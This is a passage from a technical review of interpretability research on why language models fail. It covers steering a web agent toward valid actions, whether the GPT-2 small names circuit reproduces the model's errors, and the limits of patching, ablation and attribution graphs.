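To test whether the probe's direction affects the action, Aghzal and colleagues added it to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv, where v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖.

Here w holds the probe's weights, σ holds the standard deviation of each number in the vector, and α sets the strength. The minus sign makes v point towards valid actions. The table shows some of the results. The last row uses the same vector with a different action list format.

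| Where they steered | α | Invalid actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt, layer 18 | 40 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of selector, layer 17 | 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% |
| Start of selector, layer 17 | 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Start of selector, layer 17 | 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Start of element name, layer 18 | 20 | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Start of selector, layer 17, new format | 40 | 58.1% | 7.0% |

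The best result is consistent with steering fixing 35 of 41 invalid actions and breaking 9 of 129 valid ones. At these rates, steering would cut the share of invalid actions from 32.6% to about 9.5%, a much larger reduction than the component changes achieved. Choosing the best of 30 settings somewhat overstates the effect, but steering at layer 18 worked almost as well.

The researchers added the same vector on every page, so it can't contain the selector for a particular link on CarMax. The model must have taken the selector from the prompt. In most of these errors, then, the model had access to a valid action and did not use it.

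Fixed steering corrected far fewer errors in the triage study, where the right change differed from patient to patient. For the web agent, the same steering towards copying from the prompt could be enough in every case, because any action on the list counts as a repair.

The main weakness of the 85% figure is that an action would count as fixed even if it were irrelevant to the task, such as a click on CarMax's privacy policy. The researchers don't report whether the steered agent's new actions helped with the task. Earlier evidence suggests that they might not. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), invalid actions fell from 34% to 2% when GPT-5 nano picked an action by its identifier instead of writing it out, but the model then tended to pick arbitrarily when it was uncertain.

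Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steered models that had to choose between calling a tool, asking for clarification, answering directly and declining, and checked which option they chose. In Phi-3.5, steering produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but it was also applied to 93 decisions that were already correct and made 52 of them wrong. Steering in random directions gave a net gain of 14, so a change in behaviour need not come from the direction that researchers have identified. The web-agent study does not report a random-direction control.

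The effect of the steering vector also depends on the prompt's format. The researchers replaced the JSON list of actions with a numbered list and had the model answer in the new format, keeping the tasks and selectors the same. The original vector then fixed 58.1% of the errors, which fits 18 of 31. With so few cases, the true drop from the JSON result could be anywhere from about 7 to 48 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the vector mixes information about the error with information about the format.

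A new vector trained on the numbered list might work as well as the old one did on JSON. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors trained on the same data with different prompt templates. The vectors had similar effects on behaviour, even though the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The old vector's loss of effect on the numbered list therefore shows only that one direction doesn't work equally well for both formats. The model could still use the same mechanism for both.

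It is also unclear how the steering works. It could strengthen copying from the list, or it could just make words like "Search" less likely, so that the model falls back on its next choice. Wu and colleagues tested a similar alternative for tool choice by removing the part of their steering vector that directly raises the score of the target tool's name. Steering then almost stopped working in the last layer but kept 92 to 100% of its effect in the middle layers, where the vector therefore does more than promote a word. Removing the part of the web agent's steering that lowers the score of "Search" would narrow down the explanation.

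### Proposed remedies

Aghzal and colleagues call for methods designed for agents:

- benchmarks in which researchers know what triggered each failure
- methods that trace a failure to many components and steps at once
- ways to build comparable runs when the environment keeps changing
- sparse autoencoders trained on agents' runs, because existing ones learn mostly from ordinary text
- methods that track how a model's plan and its picture of the environment change from step to step
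- tests of whether the same mechanisms appear in different kinds of agent

The case for new autoencoders is less clear than the case for comparable runs. The researchers applied one ready-made autoencoder to the last layer, and the words that its ten most relevant features promote had little to do with the errors. But this is a narrow test, and Wu and colleagues found autoencoder features in Gemma 3 4B that respond to individual tools. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trains probes on such features to detect an upcoming tool call, which doesn't require each feature to promote a recognisable word.

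Some of the difficulties come from using live websites, and solving them needs no new theory. According to the earlier version of the paper, the same computation can succeed or fail depending on the state of a site. Saved copies of the pages would remove that variation and let researchers repeat a step as often as they like. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could compare successful and failed runs of the same task because their data included several attempts at each task by the same model. For two models, the data also included the exact tokens the model read, so the researchers could replay those runs and probe the internal vectors.

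Researchers can also edit a prompt and rerun the model without looking inside it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used such edits to explain unexpected behaviour, then asked other AI agents to predict what each edit would do. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. Behavioural methods can also be better at detecting errors. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) detected wrong tool calls from internal vectors with 73 to 86% accuracy. Checking whether repeated answers agreed reached about 94%, but required running the model several times.

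The web-agent results come from a single model with 7 billion parameters, and stronger agents may fail in less predictable ways. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a more capable model's failed runs were harder to tell from its successful runs on the same task. A predictor based on the agent's visible behaviour reached an AUC of 0.83 for the weakest model but did no better than chance for the two strongest.

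## Circuits that reproduce right answers but not mistakes

Aghzal and colleagues did not find a small set of components responsible for the web agent's invented actions. But researchers have had a detailed circuit for a much simpler task since 2022. It explains how a small model usually gets the task right, and recent work has tested whether it also explains the model's mistakes.

The task is to identify the indirect object, the person who receives something. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on 100,000 such prompts. The model gave the correct name a higher score than the repeated name 99.3% of the time.

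### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names in the prompt, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. Their circuit does this with 26 attention heads, each of which matters at one position in the prompt.

| Head group | Heads | Position | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
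| Duplicate Token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and pass on the same information |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | final "to" | Read the second "John" and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | final "to" | Attend to a name and lower its score |
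| Backup Name Mover | 8 | final "to" | Copy names if the Name Movers are missing |

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position it can read, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. The S-Inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) change the Name Movers' queries so that those queries match "John" less well, which leaves "Mary" as the best match.

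To find these groups, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another without changing its other connections. They then tested what each group does. For example, they replaced the S-Inhibition heads' output with output that pointed to the wrong name. On average, the correct name led by 3.55 logits before the change and trailed by 3.16 after it.

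Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by mean ablation, replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar prompts with three different names, so that no name is repeated. The correct name still led by about 3.1 logits, 87% of its lead in the full model. They left the MLPs in place and did not explain what the MLPs do.

They also found signs that the circuit is incomplete. When they removed all three Name Movers from the model, the lead shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these heads to the circuit as Backup Name Movers. A computer search still found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

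### When the circuit does better than the model

The circuit can match the model's average lead and still differ from it on individual prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts where the two differ most. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model correctly continues with "Stephen", while the circuit strongly favours "Jacob". Necklaces and kisses were common among the worst cases, which led the researchers to suspect that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. Basketballs were also common, which makes that explanation doubtful. But any effect of the object is a problem for the proposed three steps, which involve only the names.

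The circuit can also be right on inputs where the model makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model that discards repeated names should do worse when both names are repeated. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

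Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such prompts. With two mentions of Mary, the correct name led by 2.1 logits in the model and 2.7 in the circuit. With three, it led by 1.2 in the model and 3.2 in the circuit. The circuit does better because the ablation cuts the connections through which the Duplicate Token heads would respond to the second "Mary", so the circuit only ever suppresses "John". When they restored 20 connections from the repeated mentions of Mary, the circuit's lead on the prompts with three mentions fell to 1.0, close to the model's.

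### Scoring errors separately

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits have the same weakness on ordinary prompts. They compared the circuit's choice with the model's choice instead of the correct answer. Let a(x) be 1 if the circuit and the model choose the same answer to prompt x, and 0 if they don't. Then

A_ok = average of a(x) over the prompts the model gets right,

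A_err = average of a(x) over the prompts the model gets wrong.

A_err is the error agreement. To count as a match, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer as the model.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts and gets 10 of them wrong. A circuit matches it on 985 of the 990 right answers and 1 of the 10 errors. The circuit agrees with the model on 98.6% of all prompts but only 10% of the errors. A program that always gave the right answer would agree with the model on 99% of all prompts and reproduce none of the errors.

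The real numbers are similar. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the circuit from 2022 and three circuits found by the automated methods ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The table shows how many of the model's right answers and errors each circuit reproduced. Under resample ablation, the replacement values come from a single prompt with three names rather than from an average.

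| Circuit | Size | Right answers, mean ablation | Errors, mean ablation | Right answers, resample ablation | Errors, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

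Since the only choices are the two names, a circuit that doesn't repeat one of the model's errors gives the right answer. Under mean ablation, the 2022 circuit therefore gives the right answer in about 85% of the cases the model gets wrong.

The scores depend on the type of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found the same for average scores of the same circuit. The higher error agreement under resample ablation may be partly due to chance. Under that ablation, three of the four circuits also choose the wrong name on 6 to 9% of the prompts that the model gets right, and a circuit that makes more mistakes will match more of the model's mistakes by chance.

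All three automated methods were designed to match the model's full output distribution, including on prompts it got wrong. But errors made up only about 1% of the prompts used to find the circuits, so a circuit could fail to reproduce them and still match the model closely overall. When Zhang and colleagues gave the errors half of the total weight in ACDC, agreement with the model on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the error rate in the test prompts, that means losing about 30 right answers for each additional error reproduced.

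### Other tasks and close calls

The gap is not specific to names, but its size varies a great deal. A four-layer model that had to fill in the next argument in a Python function's description got 35% of the prompts wrong. Under mean ablation, a circuit that researchers had found by hand reproduced 77.1% of the model's right answers but only 35.8% of its errors. An EAP-IG circuit for the same task reproduced 65.6% of the right answers and 69.4% of the errors. A circuit can therefore reproduce errors about as often as right answers, although this one missed about a third of both.

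Zhang and colleagues also tested larger models on multiple-choice science questions. On new questions, a circuit with 1% of Gemma 2 2B's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its errors, even though the model gave wrong answers to 38% of the questions used to find the circuit.

Part of the gap could come from answers that won by a small margin. If the model's answer scores 5 logits above the runner-up, an ablation that shifts the scores by 1 logit doesn't change the answer, but if the margin is 0.5, the same shift can reverse it. Margins are often smaller when the model is wrong, so a crude circuit would fail to reproduce errors more often than right answers, even if it left out nothing specific to errors. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer that had about the same margin.

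On the science questions, this often removed much of the gap. A circuit with 2% of Llama 3.1 8B's connections reproduced 80.0% of all the right answers to the harder questions, but only 46.7% of the right answers in the matched pairs. That was lower than the 54.9% of errors it reproduced. But for Gemma 2 2B on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at several circuit sizes.

Close calls can't explain the result for names. After matching, the circuit from 2022 still reproduced 94.9% of the right answers under mean ablation, but only 14.8% of the errors. The ablation moves close calls towards the correct name, whereas just adding noise to the scores would reverse them in both directions. This suggests that some of the omitted heads push the model towards the wrong name.

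### Adding heads until the mistakes return

Zhang and colleagues then searched for those heads. They started with the 26 heads in the circuit and considered 3,574 possible additions, each of them one head at one position. They scored each enlarged circuit C by

J(C) = A_err(C) − 8 · max(0, A_ok(C₀) − A_ok(C) − 0.005) − λP(C),

where C₀ is the original circuit, P is the average number of added head outputs per prompt, and λ sets the penalty for size. The score rewards a circuit for reproducing errors and penalises it heavily if it loses more than half a percentage point of agreement on right answers.

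The search settled on 63 additions. Zhang and colleagues tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong.

| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Right answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| Original, with a constant added to the repeated name's score | 20.4% | 98.9% |
| With 63 selected additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |

The constant shows that the original circuit lacks more than a general push towards the wrong name. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%. Restoring more of the model therefore helps somewhat regardless of which parts are restored, but most of the gain depends on which heads the search selected. Under resample ablation the gain was smaller, from 40.9% to 60.9%, but agreement on right answers also improved.

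The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors than the original circuit did, but 106 fewer of its right answers. Overall agreement with the model therefore rose only from about 98.6% to 98.7%, and a researcher who checked only that figure would hardly have noticed the difference. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the search was meant to allow. The circuit also grew from 26 heads and positions to 89, which makes it harder to understand.

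### How the object can lead to the wrong name

Zhang and colleagues traced how the additions produce the 137 recovered errors. In one, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives someone a bone. The answer should be "Sara", but the model ranks "Courtney" higher.

In most of these cases, the added heads change the signal from the S-Inhibition heads, so the Name Movers attend more to the repeated name and copy it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took the changed part of the S-Inhibition signal from the extended circuit and passed it to the original circuit's Name Movers, including its Negative and Backup Name Movers. The original circuit then chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. So the heads that normally produce the right answer can also produce the mistake when they receive a different signal.

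The object is one source of that difference. Some of the added heads carry information from the object's position to other parts of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with what the same heads would have carried if the object had been a snack, and changed nothing else. This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the replacement while holding the output of the S-Inhibition heads fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. The object's effect depends on the S-Inhibition heads in those 68 cases, but can occur without them in the other 39.

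This suggests why the original circuit misses these errors. Its heads attend mainly to the names. The ablation replaces the other heads' outputs with their average over prompts with various objects, so little information about the particular object can reach the final position.

Another group of errors starts at the correct name's position, where the extension restores five first-layer heads. Together with later MLPs, these heads change the name's keys, so that the Name Movers attend to it less and the Negative Name Movers attend to it more. Copying only these changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, at least 18 errors can arise either way.

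These interventions can both cause and remove particular wrong answers, but they don't show why "bone" misleads the model. Zhang and colleagues used only "snack" as a replacement, so the errors may disappear because the original objects were misleading or because "snack" helps the model. Trying many objects on the same prompts would distinguish these explanations. The model also probably prefers the wrong answers by small margins, so a small change could reverse them. A simple check on the full model would be to change the object in the prompt and count how many errors disappear.

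Even with the additions, the circuit fails to reproduce a quarter of the test errors (56 of 225). The MLPs were active throughout, so any part they play in the mistakes is still unexplained. Because there are only two possible answers, a circuit can also match an error for the wrong reason, and Zhang and colleagues call error agreement a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. They traced the errors of only one circuit in one small model.

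### A feature that predicts failure but does not cause it

One can also start from the failures and look for internal features associated with them. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts of the same kind. They applied a ready-made sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features to the residual stream before layer 8 (counting from 0) and compared each feature's activity on failed and successful prompts.

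The model got 79.7% of the prompts right. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, but their scoring was looser. They asked only which of the two names scored higher, whereas Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as wrong if its first word was anything other than the correct name. In Wang and colleagues' data, the model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, so another word could still be the model's top choice even when the correct name beat the other name.

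The feature most strongly associated with failure was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. An automatic label describes it as a feature for cryptographic keys. It was active almost only when the object in the prompt was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object (93.3%), compared with 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). These results do not by themselves show that the model confuses house keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names.

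Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran three checks on this explanation, and it did badly on all of them:

- They removed the feature from the residual stream at every position. Accuracy on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one prompt.
- A classifier that used the ordinary residual stream predicted failure as well as one that used the 100 best features, with an AUC of 0.93 in both cases.
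- They repeated the analysis on five random samples of prompts. The model failed on 75 to 93% of the "keys" prompts every time, but this feature came out on top in only one sample.

The word therefore has a real effect, but there is no good evidence that the feature causes it. The features were measured as an average over the last three tokens of the prompt. In a prompt that ends with "gave the keys to", those tokens include "keys", so any feature that responds to the word will appear to predict failure.

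The failed removal does not rule out "keys" as a cause of the failures. Other features also carry information about the word, and two of the four S-Inhibition heads are in layer 7 and run before the feature is removed, so "keys" could have misled the model through them. Excluding the "keys" prompts left only 19 failures, too few to say much about failures on other prompts.

It is also unclear whether these are the same mistakes that Zhang and colleagues studied, because Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not report what the model wrote instead of the correct name. Phrases like "the keys to the house" are common, so the model may have continued with "the" rather than the wrong name. In that case, the names circuit could be working normally. Comparing the scores of the two names on the 42 failed prompts would show whether the model favored the wrong one.

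## What the cases share, and what present methods cannot show

The table applies the five questions about a failure to the seven cases.

| Case | Is the information present? | Does it arrive in time? | Does the model use it? | Does an intervention repair the output? | Does the explanation reproduce the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | Yes, the model knows both facts | Often too late for the second lookup | Partly | 32–66% of failures, with the best patch chosen for each | Partly, since many errors name the bridge |
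| Letter counting | Probably | Weaker at the last prompt position | Poorly | Retraining helps, ablation rarely does | No |
| Addition | Digits yes, distant carries roughly | Unclear | The next column's carry, yes | Accuracy rises from 86.3% to 89.6% | Error rates, but not single errors |
| Two-step sums | The numbers yes, the sub-answer unclear | The model reads the numbers late | The numbers, yes | Not tested on errors | Not tested |
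| Medical triage | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | At most 19 of 79 missed hazards | No |
| Web agents | Yes, in the prompt | Probably | Often not | 85% of invalid actions, by steering | No |
| Names in GPT-2 small | Yes | Yes | Yes, but other heads distort the signal | 107 of 137 errors in the extended circuit | 75% of errors |

Only the extended names circuit reproduces individual mistakes, and its test is the easiest because the model chooses between just two names. The repair rates are not comparable, because the back-patching and web-agent studies counted repairs leniently.

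### Where the faults appear to lie

Transformers seem to fail two-hop questions because information arrives too late, and interventions support this. The best evidence is that further training of a small transformer's upper layers improved its accuracy on questions it had always failed. For pretrained models, the main evidence is back-patching, which was done without a control.

In letter counting and medical triage, the model seems to hold the information without using it in its answer. The evidence for this comes mostly from probes, because retraining a readout amounts to training another probe, and steering corrected few of the triage errors. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) shows that a high probe score on counting can be very weak evidence that a model encodes the count. A predictor given only a word's length and which letters it contains got the count right 67.6% of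 the time, and probes on the models' vectors at the answer position beat it in only 2 of 16 models. On a redesigned counting task, the best predictor of this kind reached 40.4%, and the probes beat it in 14 models, by up to 26 points. Many models therefore do carry information about the count, but a high probe score on the original task would not have shown this.

The evidence that a default answer overrides a correct one is mixed. Datta and colleagues inferred such an override from the logit lens, but when other researchers altered a late MLP in Qwen, they made more right counts wrong than wrong counts right. The clearest support from an intervention comes from the n-back task, where removing part of the other letters' content nearly always improved performance. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites a finding from 18 models that contributions against the predicted token typically total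 seven times those in its favour. Strong suppression seems to be part of ordinary predictions, so a component that lowers the right answer's score is suspicious only if it does so more in failures than in successes.

Models that accept a wrong sum seem to check it against the wrong evidence, and this diagnosis does rest on interventions. Copying amplified attention patterns made a small model reject far more wrong sums. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found related heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model has to say whether a banana is yellow, some heads respond if the fruit and the colour match, and others if they clash. The model doesn't seem to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to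 no.

The same heads distinguish the correct 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23, apparently because the model detects numbers that are 5 apart. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that it computes the sum first. Such a check would catch many wrong sums but could accept one that happens to have the expected property.

The proposed diagnosis for web agents is that the decision is spread over many components of the model. This diagnosis has the weakest support of all, because the interventions behind it mostly failed. The researchers may have changed the wrong components, or other components may have compensated. A mistake that involves many components can still be traceable. Zhang and colleagues were able to trace how the 63 components of the extended names circuit produce a wrong name.

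Two cases don't fit any of these descriptions. When models add numbers, the carry seems to be imprecise rather than late or unused. The main evidence is that a formula with random noise fits the error rates. The experiments on two-step sums traced correct answers, so they don't diagnose an error.

### Why one token is not enough

A model has to coordinate reading and writing for every token, each time with a longer input. Many failures develop over several of these steps, but most methods explain only a single step.

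Almost all the literature on mechanistic interpretability covers tasks that need only one output token, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). This restricts what researchers can study. Zhang and colleagues tested subtraction only in Llama 3.1 8B, because Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 write numbers digit by digit and their answers don't fit into one token. Web agents and triage models also need more than one token, since a web agent writes a thought, an action and a long selector, and a triage reply is a whole recommendation.

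Researchers can measure the effect of a patch on a longer output in two ways. Next-token patching keeps the written text fixed and measures how much the patch changes the prediction at each step. Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of whole outputs with and without the patch. Both use KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. By the chain rule of probability, the divergence between whole outputs of n tokens is

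D = E[D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ],

where Dᵢ is the divergence at step i, and the average E runs over all the texts that the unpatched model might write. Next-token patching on a fixed text covers only one of them. Suppose a web agent starts an element name with "Search" 60% of the time and with "Shop" 40% of the time, and a certain component matters only after "Shop". On a text that starts with "Search", patching this component would seem to have no effect.

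*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a compromise that uses the average probability of the tokens over a chosen stretch of output. But this average can change little even when an important token becomes much less likely. If nine tokens of a selector keep a probability of 0.99 and the tenth falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the average falls only from 0.98 to 0.90, although the model will now probably write a selector that doesn't work.

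### Written tokens become part of the input

A model may produce a wrong token because of text it has just written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) measured how much each part of the input contributes to the next token when a model answers questions. On average, the model's own earlier output accounted for 29% of the total, the question for 25% and the system prompt (the developer's general instructions) for 10%. Formatting tokens accounted for the remaining 36%, much of it from a start marker that carries no content.

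A reader who wants to know which words of the prompt led to the answer could easily misread such a result. When the researchers held the model's own text fixed and divided the credit among the prompt tokens only, about half of the five most important prompt tokens changed. But holding that text fixed leaves out the prompt's indirect influence on the answer through the text the model wrote. To include this influence, researchers have to change the prompt and let the model write everything again, and the two outputs may then no longer line up token by token.

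The timing of a computation is hard to establish. In Shalev Merin's two-step sums, patching the original equation had no effect when the model had copied it into its chain of thought. From that result alone, a researcher might have concluded that the equation didn't matter.

### Copies and backups

Information may also be present at several positions in the prompt. For example, the web agent that Aghzal and colleagues studied recovered a selector from the record of its earlier steps.

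Suppose two components, A and B, each carry enough information for the right answer. There are two ways to test A:

- Corrupt A in a normal run. B still supplies the information, so the answer stays right and A seems unimportant.
- Restore A in a run where both components are corrupted. The answer becomes right again, so A seems to be enough on its own.

Corrupting a component and restoring it can seem to give conflicting results, but both results are correct because the tests measure different things. If the model needs only one of A and B, corrupting A alone leaves the answer intact, and restoring A alone brings it back after both have been corrupted. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* notes that methods which corrupt one component at a time can miss this kind of redundancy. If the model needs both A and B, corrupting A spoils the answer, and restoring A alone doesn't bring it back.

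A component can also start to compensate for another only after that one is removed. In GPT-2 small, backup heads took over when researchers removed the Name Movers. Other research found similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and called it the Hydra effect.

Part of the compensation may be an arithmetic effect of layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each component reads it. Suppose two components write values of 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions, giving a combined vector of length 5, and layer normalisation rescales that vector to length 1. The component that wrote 4 then contributes 4/5, or 0.8. If a researcher removes the other component, the same 4 is rescaled to 1, so the remaining component has more influence even though its own output is unchanged.

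Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3 to 10% of the attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku to change which name the model copied. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that without this freezing, later heads compensate when others stop attending to the name.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this behaviour. It removes the main circuit, looks for components that become important only then, and adds them to the explanation. It concludes that a circuit found in the intact model can stop explaining the model once researchers disturb it. Removing a component that caused an error may therefore not correct the answer, because a backup may produce the same error.

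*Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats the replacement value as part of the problem. Setting a component to zero disturbs the model by a different amount than setting it to its average, so the two methods can give different impressions of how much other components compensate.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Researchers often use attribution graphs to trace how a model arrived at a particular token. *Circuit Tracing*, the 2025 Anthropic paper that introduced the method, replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders, which are networks that imitate the MLPs using a small number of active, ideally interpretable features. The graph shows how these features influence one another and the final logits. Because the transcoders imitate the MLPs imperfectly, the method adds the remaining error back in. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the result behaves exactly like the original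 model, but only on the prompt being studied.

Transcoders work at a single position, and only attention moves information between positions. If a feature at position s influences a feature at position t through one attention head, the size of this influence is

aₛ · aₜ · (vₜᵀ O V vₛ) · A(s, t).

Here aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the two features, and vₛ and vₜ are their directions. The matrices V and O determine what the head copies and how it writes the result. A(s, t) is the attention from position t to position s. The original method treats A(s, t) as a constant, which simplifies the calculation but leaves out why the head attended to position s.

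In an example from Kamath and colleagues, Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the output, so the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to that word. The graph didn't show why the model attended to that word rather than another, which is the whole explanation in this case. They write that the graphs are useless for many prompts because of this gap. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds such graphs for an image generator, has the same limitation.

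The gap matters especially when explaining mistakes. In the names task, GPT-2 small often went wrong because other heads changed where the Name Movers attended. A graph with fixed attention would show that the model copied the wrong name, but not why it did.

### Recent progress in explaining attention

Kamath and colleagues fill part of the gap by breaking down each attention score. If the vectors at the attending position (the query side) and the attended position (the key side) are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

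score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ) + remainder.

In this formula, aᵢ and bⱼ are the strengths of a query-side feature fᵢ and a key-side feature gⱼ, and W is a matrix specific to the head. The remainder covers constant terms and whatever the features don't capture. Researchers can rank the feature pairs by the size of their contributions to see which ones drew the head's attention.

At the second "Aunt", the important heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunts' names instead. In a multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a feature that marks the correct answer. Moving this feature to a wrong option changed the model's choice.

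These interventions support the explanations, but the method has limits. The attention a head gives to a position depends on that position's score relative to the others. If the right position has a score of 2 and its only competitor has a score of 1, the right position gets 73% of the attention. If the competitor's score rises to 3, the right position's share falls to 27%, even though its own score hasn't changed. For now, researchers have to search for such competition by hand. In the multiple-choice example, errors in the replacement features also hid how the model identified the correct answer. The published examples are all prompts that Haiku completes correctly, so nobody has yet shown how well the method diagnoses a natural mistake.

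Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, take the competition into account. Their method, ACC++, works in four steps:

1. Choose a head and the two positions between which it moves information.
2. Split the vector at each position into the contributions of earlier components.
3. Split each contribution further, along the directions to which the head responds. Each piece is a candidate signal.
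4. Rank the signals by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax, and remove them from the top down until the weight falls below a threshold.

The removed signals explain that head's attention. The method then repeats the procedure on the heads that produced those signals, and so on back to the input. It needs only one normal run of the model, with no transcoders and no second prompt for comparison.

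On the task of choosing between two names, an earlier version of the method produced graphs for Gemma 2 2B that averaged 688 nodes and 7,086 connections. ACC++ reduced these averages to 87 nodes and 215 connections. A language model then wrote a short description of each signal, and another test checked whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than it fitted random text. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma. The test is lenient, because a description can pass it and still miss much of what a signal does. Gemma is the largest of the three models and had the lowest share, which is not encouraging for larger models.

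The graphs also show why one circuit per task may be too few. In GPT-2 small, the signals depend on the order of the two names, and in Pythia they depend on small changes in wording. Across prompts in different languages, the models reused many of the same components but often passed different signals between them. A circuit that lists only components would miss these differences, and averaging over prompts could mix several mechanisms.

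ACC++ begins its trace at the components that affect a chosen output, such as the correct answer. To explain a mistake, researchers would have to begin with whatever favours the wrong answer over the right one. This seems feasible, but it would still explain only a single token. The tests also covered only three models, each with at most about 2 billion parameters.

Other researchers replace the attention layers with parts that are easier to interpret. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Lorsa, which splits attention into many small units. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that combines Lorsa units with transcoders in graphs for Qwen3 1.7B. For each unit, the tool lists the pairs of features that led it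 to attend where it did. The announcement reports no test of the tool on a model's failures.

Another option is to train a model to attend to fewer positions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs from before and after the retraining. The retrained model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the total influence. The graphs are simpler, but they describe the retrained model. Before using them to explain a mistake the original model made, researchers would have to check that the retrained model makes the same mistake for the same reason.

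### Tracing an answer back through several tokens

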